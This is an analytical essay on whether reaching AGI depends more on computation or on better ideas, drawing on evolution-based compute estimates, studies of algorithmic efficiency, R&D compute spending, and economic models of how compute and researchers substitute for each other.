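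Natural selection was also a wasteful way to get intelligence. Brains use energy and slow down growth, so being cleverer can do an animal more harm than good. Much of the selection acted on contests between immune systems and parasites, and the same lethal mutations kept recurring. Engineers could avoid this waste, and Shulman and Bostrom say that doing so might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. That would lower the estimate from 10^41 FLOP to 10^36, 10^31 or 10^16 FLOP, and a single $10,000 chip from 2020 could perform the last of these in under two minutes. This range is so wide that the anchor is of very little use for estimating how much computation an efficient search would need.

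Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, try to tighten the estimate by converting all the energy the Earth has received from the Sun into FLOP, at the efficiency of a brain or a whole human body. They give upper limits of 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40 FLOP, both slightly below Cotra's figure. But the Earth receives about 10^17 watts of sunlight, which over a billion years would come to about 10^47 FLOP at the brain's efficiency of 10^15 FLOP/s for 20 watts. The method as described therefore seems to give a much higher limit than they report, so their draft is not a good reason to lower the anchor.

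Shulman and Bostrom also consider the argument that if a blind process could find human-level intelligence without great difficulty, perhaps engineers can find it by their own methods rather than by repeating evolution. In the comments on *10 quick takes about AGI*, the post's author supports this with the examples of engines and computer chips. Someone who tried designs at random would face a combinatorial explosion, yet people have designed both with far fewer trials than evolution would need. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the evidence for this optimism about engineers has to come from outside evolution, because the history of animals can't show how good people are at inventing algorithms.

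### Did evolution succeed by luck?

Cotra's figure of 10^41 FLOP covers one planet's history, in which the search succeeded. *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018) warns that a successful evolutionary run does not show that the same amount of computation would be enough next time. If only one run in ten succeeds, the expected computation rises to 10^42 FLOP, and if success is much rarer, it becomes absurdly large.

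We can't estimate how often evolution produces intelligence from the fact that it produced us. Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In the first, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life produce intelligence. In the second, workable algorithms are so rare that only one in 10^1000 planets with life does. Either way, every civilisation that studies its own past will find that evolution succeeded, because nobody exists to observe the failures. This is called an observer selection effect.

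Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom explain the disagreement with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people, in rooms 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of the set of all observers of your kind. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, and had a 1% chance if it landed tails, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence also favours hypotheses with more observers. Tails creates 100 times as many people, so it was 100 times as likely as heads before you learned your room number. Learning the number cancels this advantage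 and leaves even odds.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) overwhelmingly favors the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily. If it does, there are 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us, so the easy hypothesis becomes 10^1000 times as likely. Hardly any biological evidence could outweigh that. Some people consider this a reason to distrust SIA. SIA also makes it certain that the world contains infinitely many observers like us, if we give that idea any chance at all to begin with. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) treats our own evolution as uninformative, so its supporters have to look for evidence that observers wouldn't see automatically.

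Convergent evolution provides some evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Observers will always find that intelligence evolved in their own ancestry, but they won't necessarily find it in other lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools too, and one called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. So evolving a fairly clever animal from one with a primitive nervous system can't have required extraordinary luck, unless that luck came before the lines split.

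In lecture slides, Shulman lists the remaining explanations. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily once nervous systems exist. The step from a chimpanzee, crow or octopus to a human may be the hard one. Or the common ancestor of these animals may, by great luck, have had an unusually extensible kind of brain. Shulman and Bostrom add that an octopus may use algorithms that don't scale up to human-level thought, much as a chess program can't be extended to other work. Humans are the only known species at their level, but this is weak evidence that the final step is hard, because the first species to reach that level may prevent others from doing so.

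The timing of evolution also gives a clue to how many hard steps intelligence required. Suppose it required n hard steps in sequence, each of which would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. Among planets that complete all of them in time, the chance of finishing by time t is about (t/t_0)^n, where t_0 is the habitable period. Intelligence took 4.5 billion years to appear on Earth, which may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion. The chance of finishing this early is (4.5/5.6)^7, or about 20%, for seven hard steps, and about 3 in 10 billion for a hundred. Earth's history therefore probably contains only a few hard steps, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one occurred in the 6 million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees.

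But we can infer almost nothing about how hard each step was from its timing. In an example from the economist Robin Hanson, people have an hour to pick five locks, and we hear only from those who succeed. One lock might take a million years on average, yet the successful lockpickers would still have opened it in 12 to 18 minutes. A single enormously improbable step in our history would be just as hard to recognise from its timing.

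### Kosoy's conjecture

In *Computation complexity of AGI design*, Vanessa Kosoy, posting under the name Squark, conjectured that the search for an AGI program is intractable, even though the program runs efficiently once found. She imagines scoring every possible program for intelligence, with a measure like the one Legg and Hutter defined. Designing an AGI then means finding a program with a high score, and she suspects that the computation this takes grows exponentially with the program's length.

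Her measure of difficulty is Levin–Kolmogorov complexity. For a piece of code x, this is the smallest value of

L(p) + log_2 T(p)

among all programs p that print x, where L(p) is the length of p in bits and T(p) is the number of steps it runs for. A search that tries every program, and gives shorter ones more time, takes about 2^k steps to find code of complexity k. At k = 136, that is 10^41 steps, as many as there are operations in Cotra's evolution anchor. At k = 300, it is 10^90.

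Kosoy gave three reasons for the conjecture and described the links as suggestive. First, an AGI would be a "magic wand" that solves all other problems, and mathematics tends to rule out algorithms that are too good to be true. Second, Solomonoff induction takes exponential time even when its programs have a time limit. Third, reasoning under logical uncertainty, which she expects an AGI to need, seems closely related to whether P = NP.

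If the search is this hard, evolution's success needs explaining. Kosoy attributes it to extraordinary luck, hidden by the observer selection effect. She divides human intelligence into an easy module E, which natural selection can improve gradually, and a hard module H, which contains most of the complexity. In her account, an early version of E first worked with a substitute for H, a rough heuristic that was good enough in a narrow range of situations. Then H appeared by chance in a chimpanzee-like ancestor, and natural selection quickly adapted E to use it, producing modern humans.

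She checked whether the timing was evidence against this story. A chance event as rare as H should not happen soon after the body becomes able to use it. She suggested hands as the most relevant preparation and dated them to about 100 million years ago. She compared this with the roughly 600 million years left before Earth's trees die out, and judged 100 million years long enough that luck could still be the explanation.

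In that case, engineers couldn't design an AGI from scratch. They would have to reverse-engineer the brain, copy H and improve E. More computation would hardly help, since each doubling adds only one bit to the complexity the search can reach. A theory of intelligence might not help either, because the difficulty would be in the code itself.

Commenters disputed nearly every part of the argument. Several said that exponential growth in the worst case does not make a particular target infeasible, and that engineers need only a good enough program, not the best one of its length. Kosoy agreed that human-level AGI might be feasible even if the general problem is exponential, but still thought that a proof of hardness should make people less optimistic. Another commenter noted that a program that solves satisfiability puzzles can be very short, although it may take exponential time to run. Likewise,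 an AGI may face hard problems even if its code is not hard to find.

Another objection came from biology. Every human embryo reliably develops into a thinking being from a few tens of thousands of genes, without new luck, so one commenter argued that whoever worked out how this happens would be well on the way to AGI. Kosoy had already allowed for reverse engineering, so this objection is about how difficult it would be. Others argued that octopuses, dolphins and birds leave only a narrow range where the hard step could fall. Programs could also already beat people at chess and schedule deliveries, which chimpanzees can't do, but struggled with the vision and movement that chimpanzees find easy. This suggested to one commenter that the step from worm to chimpanzee was harder than the step from chimpanzee to human. Kosoy replied that she was more confident that a hard step existed than that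 it came between chimpanzees and humans.

After reading Shulman and Bostrom's paper, she called her treatment of observer selection "unforgivably oversimplified". She did not withdraw the conclusion.

The conjecture requires H to be indivisible. Suppose a module has 300 bits of complexity but consists of ten 30-bit parts, each useful without the others. Finding the parts one at a time takes about 10 × 2^30 steps, or 10^10, instead of 10^90. Evolution must have worked mostly this way. The human genome contains about 6 billion bits, which allows roughly 10^(1.8 billion) possible genomes, but only 10^30 to 10^40 creatures have ever lived, according to an estimate that Shulman and Bostrom cite. Kosoy gives no independent reason to think one part of the mind was an exception.

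Language models are evidence against the conjecture. According to *10 quick takes about AGI*, they acquired some ability to reason abstractly as a by-product of predicting text, which suggests that a search can find such reasoning more easily than most people expected 10 or 15 years earlier. Kosoy could reply that H is whatever these models still lack, but each new ability they acquire leaves less for H to explain.

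### Inferring the design from human behaviour

Researchers could shorten the list of candidates by studying people to work out which theory of cognition is true. *How hard is cognitive science?* (Rich, de Haan et al., 2021) claims that this inference is intractable too. Van Rooij co-wrote the paper, and its set-up resembles her later argument about machine learning.

Their imaginary scientist, Dr. Conjectura, has a table of situations and the behaviour that people showed in each. The table might record choices between products, for example. Conjectura might assume that each person assigns a value to every product and picks any product whose value exceeds a threshold. Conjectura must then find values and thresholds that fit every choice in the table. In general, Conjectura looks for a description, at most K symbols long, of a function or algorithm that could have produced the data.

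The assumptions make the task as easy as possible. The data contain no errors, Conjectura knows which general class of mechanisms the mind belongs to, and the mind computes something tractable. The limit K exists because an explanation has to fit into an article or a book.

Rich and colleagues prove that if explanations can be any length, no algorithm solves this problem for every scientific language Conjectura might use. If their length is limited, an algorithm can always solve it by trying every explanation, but for some languages no polynomial-time algorithm exists, assuming the usual conjectures of complexity theory. The result still holds if an explanation has to fit only half the data, and even if the system under study is a very simple machine with a limited number of internal states.

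Checking a proposed explanation, however, is tractable, so a scientist who finds a good theory can recognise it quickly, at least in this idealised setting. In the search calculation, this means that each test takes little computation but there are too many candidates. Rich and colleagues conclude that no fixed procedure can replace scientific judgement, and recommend that the field encourage many different approaches.

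Against Professional Philosophy's *Intractability in Cognitive Science* (2025) goes further and presents the theorems as a problem for the view that the mind is a machine. That doesn't follow, because the theorems assume that the system under study computes a tractable function, and a system can be an ordinary machine even if outsiders can't efficiently infer its mechanism from its behaviour.

The theorems are also weaker evidence about AI than they might seem. Like the Ingenia theorem, they concern a procedure that has to work on every possible data set, and human behaviour may be a much easier case. Engineers also don't need to solve Conjectura's problem, since an AGI need not work as a human mind does. Its description can run to billions of parameters that nobody could publish in a book or understand. The theorems are a better argument against trying to reach AGI by having psychologists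 first work out the true theory of the mind from experiments and engineers then build it.

### Searches that have found new learning algorithms

Programs have already discovered learning algorithms that outperform the ones people designed, though only for narrow purposes. The clearest case is reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Every such system has an update rule, which turns its experience into changes to its parameters. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) note that people had found the existing rules by hand through years of research, and set out to have a program discover a whole rule from data. At the time, they called it an open question whether a program could find alternatives to basic concepts such as the value function, a system's estimate of the rewards still to come.

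Five years later, some of the same researchers reported a rule that beat the hand-designed ones (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025, *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*). To find it, they had agents learn to play games using a candidate rule, while an outer process changed the rule to make the agents learn better.

*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that a rule called Disco57 scored 13.86 on a standard set of Atari games, higher than earlier hand-designed rules. The score is an interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results so that a few extreme games can't dominate it. The rule also worked on benchmarks that the search had not used, including the dungeon game NetHack. A second rule, Disco103, came from a more varied set of environments and did better.

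The rule discovered on one collection of games also worked on others, so researchers did not have to repeat the search for every new task. This is some evidence that small trials can predict what happens elsewhere. More variety in the search also produced a better rule. Oh and colleagues suggest that automated methods which make good use of more data and computation may one day lead the design of such algorithms, as the computation view would predict. However, NetHack is still a game with clear rewards, and nobody has shown that a rule discovered this way also works best in systems that do general cognitive work.

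People had also designed most of what surrounded the rule. They chose the games, defined success and decided that the agents would be neural networks that learn from rewards. Similarly, the networks in the 2017 search for image classifiers used operations that people had already invented, such as convolutions. In both cases, people had used their knowledge to rule out nearly all possible programs before the search began.

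Language models offer another way to shorten the list, because they can propose code for new algorithms instead of leaving the search to random changes. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang et al., 2025) compares this approach with others, including evolutionary search over neural networks that serve as the learning rule, on several parts of the reinforcement learning process. The paper notes that such comparisons had been severely lacking. A language model has learned from code and papers that people wrote, so its proposals start from existing ideas. This makes promising candidates more common, but may also keep the search close to what researchers have already tried.

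All these searches used an automatic test that took little computation. A game returns a score, and a labelled photograph has a right answer. General intelligence has no comparable test, and the abilities that matter may become apparent only after months of work. A laboratory could use the same methods to look for a better learning rule or a better memory if it found a short task that predicted success at long ones. Without such a task, each candidate needs something close to a full-scale trial, and testing a million designs takes 10^30 FLOP instead of 10^26.

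## Has past progress come from more computation or from better ideas?

People invented nearly all the methods that AI systems use today while computers were becoming vastly faster, so both sides of the debate can cite the field's history as evidence.

The best-known argument for computation is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that general methods that exploit growing computation have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of a particular task. In chess, many researchers built programs around players' understanding of the game, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov by massive search. The same happened in Go twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves.

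Speech recognition and computer vision followed the same pattern. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency, some entrants built knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract into their programs. They lost to statistical methods that used far more computation, and deep learning later outperformed those methods with even less built-in knowledge. Early vision programs searched for edges or cylinder-like shapes, but researchers have since abandoned that approach in favour of neural networks.

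Sutton attributes the pattern to the falling price of computation. Researchers usually plan as if computing power were fixed, which leaves adding their own knowledge as one of the few ways to improve a system. This helps at first, but then progress levels off. Within a few more years computers are much faster, and a general method that can use the extra speed overtakes the specialised one.

However, all four victories also needed ideas. Shannon's exhaustive search would have outlasted the universe, so Deep Blue could not have used it. *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) describes AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, as a hybrid in which search explored sequences of moves and neural networks estimated how likely each was to win. Sutton himself notes that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances, which are human assumptions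 about images. Without the transformer, language models would have gained much less from larger computers.

The essay is therefore mainly about looking for ideas that become more useful as computation grows. It is good evidence against working out how people see or speak and then programming a machine to do the same, but it does not show that researchers already have every general method they need. Bennett accepts that scaling will eventually work, but complains that "eventually is doing all the work in that sentence". He thinks that better hardware removed an earlier bottleneck, and that the bottlenecks now are sample efficiency and energy efficiency.

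### Splitting progress in two

Analysts compare the two contributions by splitting effective compute into its two factors, physical computation and the efficiency of the methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in the training compute of the largest models at about 5× a year and improvement in algorithmic efficiency at 2–6× a year. With efficiency growing 3× a year, effective compute grows 5 × 3 = 15 times a year. Because the two factors multiply, analysts compare them on a logarithmic scale, where computation's share of the growth is

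log 5 / log 15 ≈ 59%.

Better methods account for the other 41%. Computation's share rises to 70% if efficiency grows only 2× a year and falls to 47% if efficiency grows 6×. Efficiency growth is uncertain enough that either computation or better methods could have contributed more.

These shares show which factor grew faster, not which one is the bottleneck. If companies find it easier to buy chips than to discover better methods, computation will have the larger share even if a new method would bring AGI much closer.

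### How fast have methods improved?

The cleanest test would run old and new methods on both old and new computers. Researchers have done this for programs that solve satisfiability puzzles. Programs from 2019 running on computers from 1999 solved about as many puzzles as programs from the early 2000s running on computers from 2019. Over those twenty years, better ideas and better hardware improved results on these puzzles by about the same amount.

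*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) tracked how much computation it took to train a neural network to the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012. By 2019, it took 44 times less. Efficiency had doubled every 16 months, while Moore's law would have made hardware 11 times as efficient over the same period. But choosing an easier or harder target can change the estimated pace about tenfold, according to *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022). Old methods can reach an easy target with a little more computation, which makes new methods look less valuable.

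Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used statistics instead of retraining old systems. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text. They started from a known formula for a model's loss L, its error in predicting the next piece of text:

L = L_0 + a/N^α + b/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. They then assumed that each parameter and each piece of data becomes more effective every year at a constant rate, and estimated this rate from the results.

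Ho and colleagues found that the computation needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), an efficiency gain of about 2.7× a year. Extended over 2014 to 2023, this trend implies a total gain of about 22,000×, though they warned that they had not directly observed a gain that large in their data. Physical computation grew about a millionfold over the same period, so it would account for 58% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. In a second calculation, which averages how much each factor reduced the loss, computation and data together account for 60–95% of the improvement.

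Comparing models over longer periods is difficult because old tests become too easy and new ones are too hard for old models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability and difficulty. They then modelled a system's capability c as

c = k × ln F + b,

where F is its training compute in FLOP, k is how much extra computation helps, and b is the quality of its methods and data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within the same family, since these share a training recipe. The average over three families of Llama models, which Meta released, was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, equivalent to an efficiency gain of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year.

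This estimate is very sensitive to k. One Llama family gave k = 0.20 and an efficiency gain of about 4× a year, while another gave k = 0.12 and about 20×. A lower k means computation helped less, so better methods have to account for more of the improvement. The full range is 1–50× a year, where 1× means methods did not improve at all.

Some estimates are higher because they track how fast later developers can reduce the computation needed to match an existing level of capability. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, is one such estimate from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. Scher took models from 2023 to 2025, found the ones that had reached each capability level with the least training compute so far, and fitted a line through them. The required compute fell by a median of 16× a year across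 levels, and by a weighted average of about 60×.

Each of these lines is based on only two to eight models, and the individual rates range from 2× to 30,000× a year. A critic objected that the result depended on two models trained with unusually inefficient methods, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Scher repeated the calculation without them and got the same median and an average of 44×. The critic withdrew that claim but still thought the method unreliable, because its results vary so widely and change with seemingly minor choices. The critic also thought the estimate too high, partly because newer models are more likely to have been tuned to do well on benchmarks. Their forecasts for the following year were similar. Scher guessed 20×, with an 80% interval of 2–200×, and the critic's forecast implied about 13×.

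Catching up can be much faster than progress at the frontier because later developers can use distillation, training a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of its training compute. The usual count leaves out the computation used to train the larger model. A 60-fold annual saving therefore matters for how quickly AI spreads, but AGI would be a new capability, so its first developers would have no stronger model to copy.

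The 2024 study also excludes improvements made after the initial training on text, such as training a model to reason step by step, while the later studies include some of them. The 2024 study assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this assumption could reduce the estimated growth rate to as little as a ninth.

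*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much computation as others to reach the same capability. It attributes progress at the frontier mainly to training compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold, while improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. Counting just those two factors on a logarithmic scale, computation supplied about 81% of the growth. Even if the leading developers had also gained a full 61-fold from their own methods, computation's share would still be about 58%.

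Anson Ho, who led both studies above and wrote the Epoch AI essay, considers the evidence "pretty shoddy". His best guess is that efficiency improves about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2–50×. If the 10× figure is right, better methods have recently contributed more than computation.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

If methods became 22,000 times as efficient, it should be possible to find the ideas responsible. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) looks for them with ablation experiments, which remove or replace one component of a system to see how much more computation the system then needs for the same result.

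Most components of a small transformer each saved less than a factor of two in computation. With all the tested improvements combined, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the older design it replaced. The individual savings multiply to 21.7×, so the improvements partly overlapped. The total was still below 100× after including published estimates for other innovations.

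Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with computation. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much computation as transformers to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, they estimated that moving from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the computation needed by a factor of 352.

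The other large gain came from a better rule for dividing computation between the size of a network and the amount of training data. Developers had been making networks too large for their data, and correcting this gave a 3.7× gain at the same scale. All the remaining innovations together added 2.6×. The reconstructed total is 3,360×, and the two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of its logarithm. At 10^16 FLOP, the total could be as low as 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law would give over ten years.

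A single idea can look like steady progress if its advantage grows with computation. Suppose a new design is twice as efficient as the old one at 10^17 FLOP, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in computation. At 10^22 FLOP it is 64 times as efficient. If training runs grow tenfold a year over that range, analysts will see efficiency double every year for five years without any further ideas.

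Measured progress also depends on the choice of baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger transformers that use only some of their parameters for each input. The efficiency of this series grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

This makes it hard to say how much of the gain belongs to computation and how much to ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the problem with an extreme formula in which

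capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If both start at 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 100 on its own changes nothing, because there isn't enough computation to use the better algorithms. Raising T to 100 on its own increases capability to 1,000. Raising both increases it to 10,000. The last factor of ten needs the new algorithms and the new computation together, so no calculation can divide it fairly between them.

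The evidence that real systems behave this way is suggestive but limited. The LSTM experiments used less than about 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates the trend by five orders of magnitude. Better settings for large LSTMs might also narrow the gap. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain when the difference between the slopes is 25% larger or smaller, but the reconstructed gain is 6.5 times smaller than the original 22,000×. Ho adds that AI systems have recently improved without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily.

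In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, while switching recipes reduced it by a factor of only 3.7. Much of the improvement in data came from better ways of choosing which web pages to keep.

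Better data filtering counts as algorithmic progress under the definition used here, because it gives the same result with less computation. But it has little to do with understanding intelligence. If most of the measured efficiency gain comes from better data, that gain supports the theory view less than the phrase "better ideas" suggests.

Patel and Han still think the work on models shouldn't be dismissed. In their view, it mainly made it possible to use more computation, by preventing training from breaking down and working around limits on memory and bandwidth. They also caution that their models were tiny by current standards, and that careful filtering may matter less for large ones.

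### What if one input had grown more slowly?

In surveys, the research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers how much less progress there would have been with half the hardware gains, half the researcher effort or half the algorithmic progress. Any answer depends on how these inputs affect one another.

In the earlier example, computation grows 5× a year and efficiency grows 3×. If the two are independent, halving the growth of computation on a logarithmic scale removes 30% of the growth in effective compute, and halving the growth of efficiency removes 20%. But if efficiency improves only as computation grows, halving the growth of computation also halves the growth of efficiency, and the loss rises to 50%.

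Slower hardware growth might also have kept researchers from discovering some ideas. One commenter discussing *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that if the price of computation had stayed constant, most algorithmic innovations would never have happened, because researchers could not have afforded the trial and error behind them. If so, dividing past gains between computation and ideas greatly understates the importance of computation.

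*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, however, raises the possibility that researchers developed methods that work best at large scale because they expected computation to keep growing. With less of it, they might have looked for methods that work well at small scale, and slower hardware growth would then have slowed progress less than the historical record suggests. Nobody can observe that alternative history, so the record alone can't show how much progress depended on computation.

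It also can't show that an untried idea is unnecessary. These studies measure how much computation existing ideas saved on tasks that AI systems could already do to some extent. A similar study in 2016, when LSTMs were still a leading design, would not have revealed that a different architecture might be hundreds of times as efficient at a larger scale. If AGI requires a kind of continual learning that no current system has, effective compute could keep growing at the same rate without anyone discovering it.

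The balance between computation and ideas may also change over time. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and expects another age of research from 2026. If he is right, the large contribution of computation in the early 2020s is weak evidence of what the next advance will need.

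## Does finding better ideas itself depend on computation?

Sutskever may be right that AI is entering another age of research, but computation will matter less only if that research needs little of it. Testing an idea in machine learning usually means training a network, because nobody can work out on paper how a new architecture or learning rule will change what the network learns.

Some ideas take very little computation to develop. For example, if researchers can prove that a new way of doing a calculation always gives the same answer as the old one, they can skip the training run and only check that the new way is faster. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading open language models and found that nine took a negligible number of FLOP to develop, for similar reasons.

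Other ideas need testing at scale because small trials can mislead. Even a theory that explains why an idea works may rest on an assumption that fails in larger networks, so a company has good reason to test the idea at several scales before using it in its largest training run.

### Where the computation goes

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of this went to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Epoch AI put the projected total for 2025 at about $9 billion.

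Newer figures come from two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how many FLOP it took to train each released model and converts these estimates into dollars. Final training runs took 22.6% of the $141 million that MiniMax spent on research computation and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. The percentages are rough because the conversion relies on assumptions about chip prices and how busy the chips were.

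Companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, since they can copy what has worked for the leaders. MiniMax's higher percentage fits this expectation, but Z.ai's percentage doesn't. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion.

These figures measure money, and a dollar spent on experiments usually buys fewer FLOP than one spent on final runs because chips sit idle between experiments and after failures. If OpenAI's experiments used chips half as efficiently as its final runs, 90% of the spending bought about 82% of the FLOP. Some of that computation produced training data instead of testing ideas. The share of computation used to test ideas is therefore somewhat less than 90%, but probably still much more than the share used in final runs.

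### How much computation did past ideas take?

Large budgets for experiments do not prove that good ideas need them. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, added up the computation used in the papers that introduced the innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips, and training Grok 4 took about 12 million times as much. Developing ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, took almost no FLOP, but testing it required hardware capable of 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

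Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible under strict limits on computation. About half would have been possible with no more computation than was used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. About half would also have been possible with only eight H100s, Nvidia chips that large laboratories buy by the thousand.

However, among innovations that took more than negligible computation, the FLOP used rose about 2.5× a year, while the computation a dollar could buy rose about 1.3×. If the trend continues, the median innovation of this kind will take 10^24 FLOP in 2028.

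Barnett's totals leave out failed attempts, the earlier work that each innovation built on, and most of the later tests that showed it still worked at scale. These omissions could explain why laboratories spend billions on research even though the published ideas took so little computation. Suppose fifty ideas fail for each one that works, and every trial takes as much computation as the transformer paper. All the trials together would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP. Confirming that the successful idea works at scale, in a run one five-hundredth the size of Grok 4's, would take 10^24 FLOP, about 500 times as much.

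Those numbers are only an illustration, but they imply that a small group could discover the right idea while only a well-funded laboratory could confirm it. Barnett's totals are also not the minimum needed, because researchers with less computation would have used it more carefully and might have looked for different ideas.

### Can more researchers make up for less computation?

A researcher with few chips can think harder about which experiments to run. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula in which research output is

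F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where K is experiment compute, L is research labour, and γ is the weight given to computation. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either one limits output.

Take σ = 0.5 and equal weights, so that γ = 0.5. Both inner exponents become −1, and the formula reduces to

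F = 2 / (1/K + 1/L).

With one unit of each input, output is 2/(1 + 1) = 1. Ten times as many researchers raise it to 2/(1 + 0.1) ≈ 1.82. As the number of researchers, L, grows without limit, 1/L approaches zero and output approaches 2. More researchers with the same computation can at most double output, because they have too few machines to test their ideas. More computation with the same number of researchers can also at most double it.

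With computation fixed and equal weights, research output grows as follows:

| Researchers | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.33× | 1.41× | 1.46× |
| 10× | 1.82× | 3.16× | 4.33× |
| 100× | 1.98× | 10× | 30× |
| Unlimited | 2× | No limit | No limit |

The elasticity makes little difference when a laboratory doubles its staff but a large difference when the staff grows a hundredfold. Past hiring is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if AI systems could do researchers' work and a company could run millions of copies.

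Whitfill and Wu work out when such copies would set off an "intelligence explosion", in which better algorithms allow more copies, which find still better algorithms, at an ever faster rate. They suppose that

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F^λ,

where A is the quality of the algorithms, θ is a constant, φ describes how existing progress affects the next discovery, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If σ is above 1, an explosion with fixed hardware requires φ + λ > 1, which they consider possible. If σ is below 1, F has a ceiling, and an explosion requires φ > 1. But in that case progress would accelerate without limit even with a fixed number of human researchers, and they find this fairly implausible.

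### Two estimates with opposite answers

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. If computation and researchers are good substitutes, laboratories should shift strongly towards computation as it becomes cheaper relative to wages. Halving the relative price of computation leads a laboratory to use four times as much of it per researcher if σ = 2, but only 1.4 times as much if σ = 0.5.

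Counting computation in FLOP gives an estimated σ of 2.58, which makes computation and researchers strong substitutes. Counting it in experiments close to the size of the newest models gives an estimate of −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The estimates differ because FLOP became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. Laboratories bought so much more computation per employee that computation took up a larger share of their spending. If the relevant input is FLOP, they were replacing people with computation as it became cheaper. But the newest models grew faster than the price of computation fell, so the cost of an experiment near their size rose faster than wages. If such experiments are the relevant input, laboratories kept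 buying them as their price rose, which suggests that researchers could not replace them.

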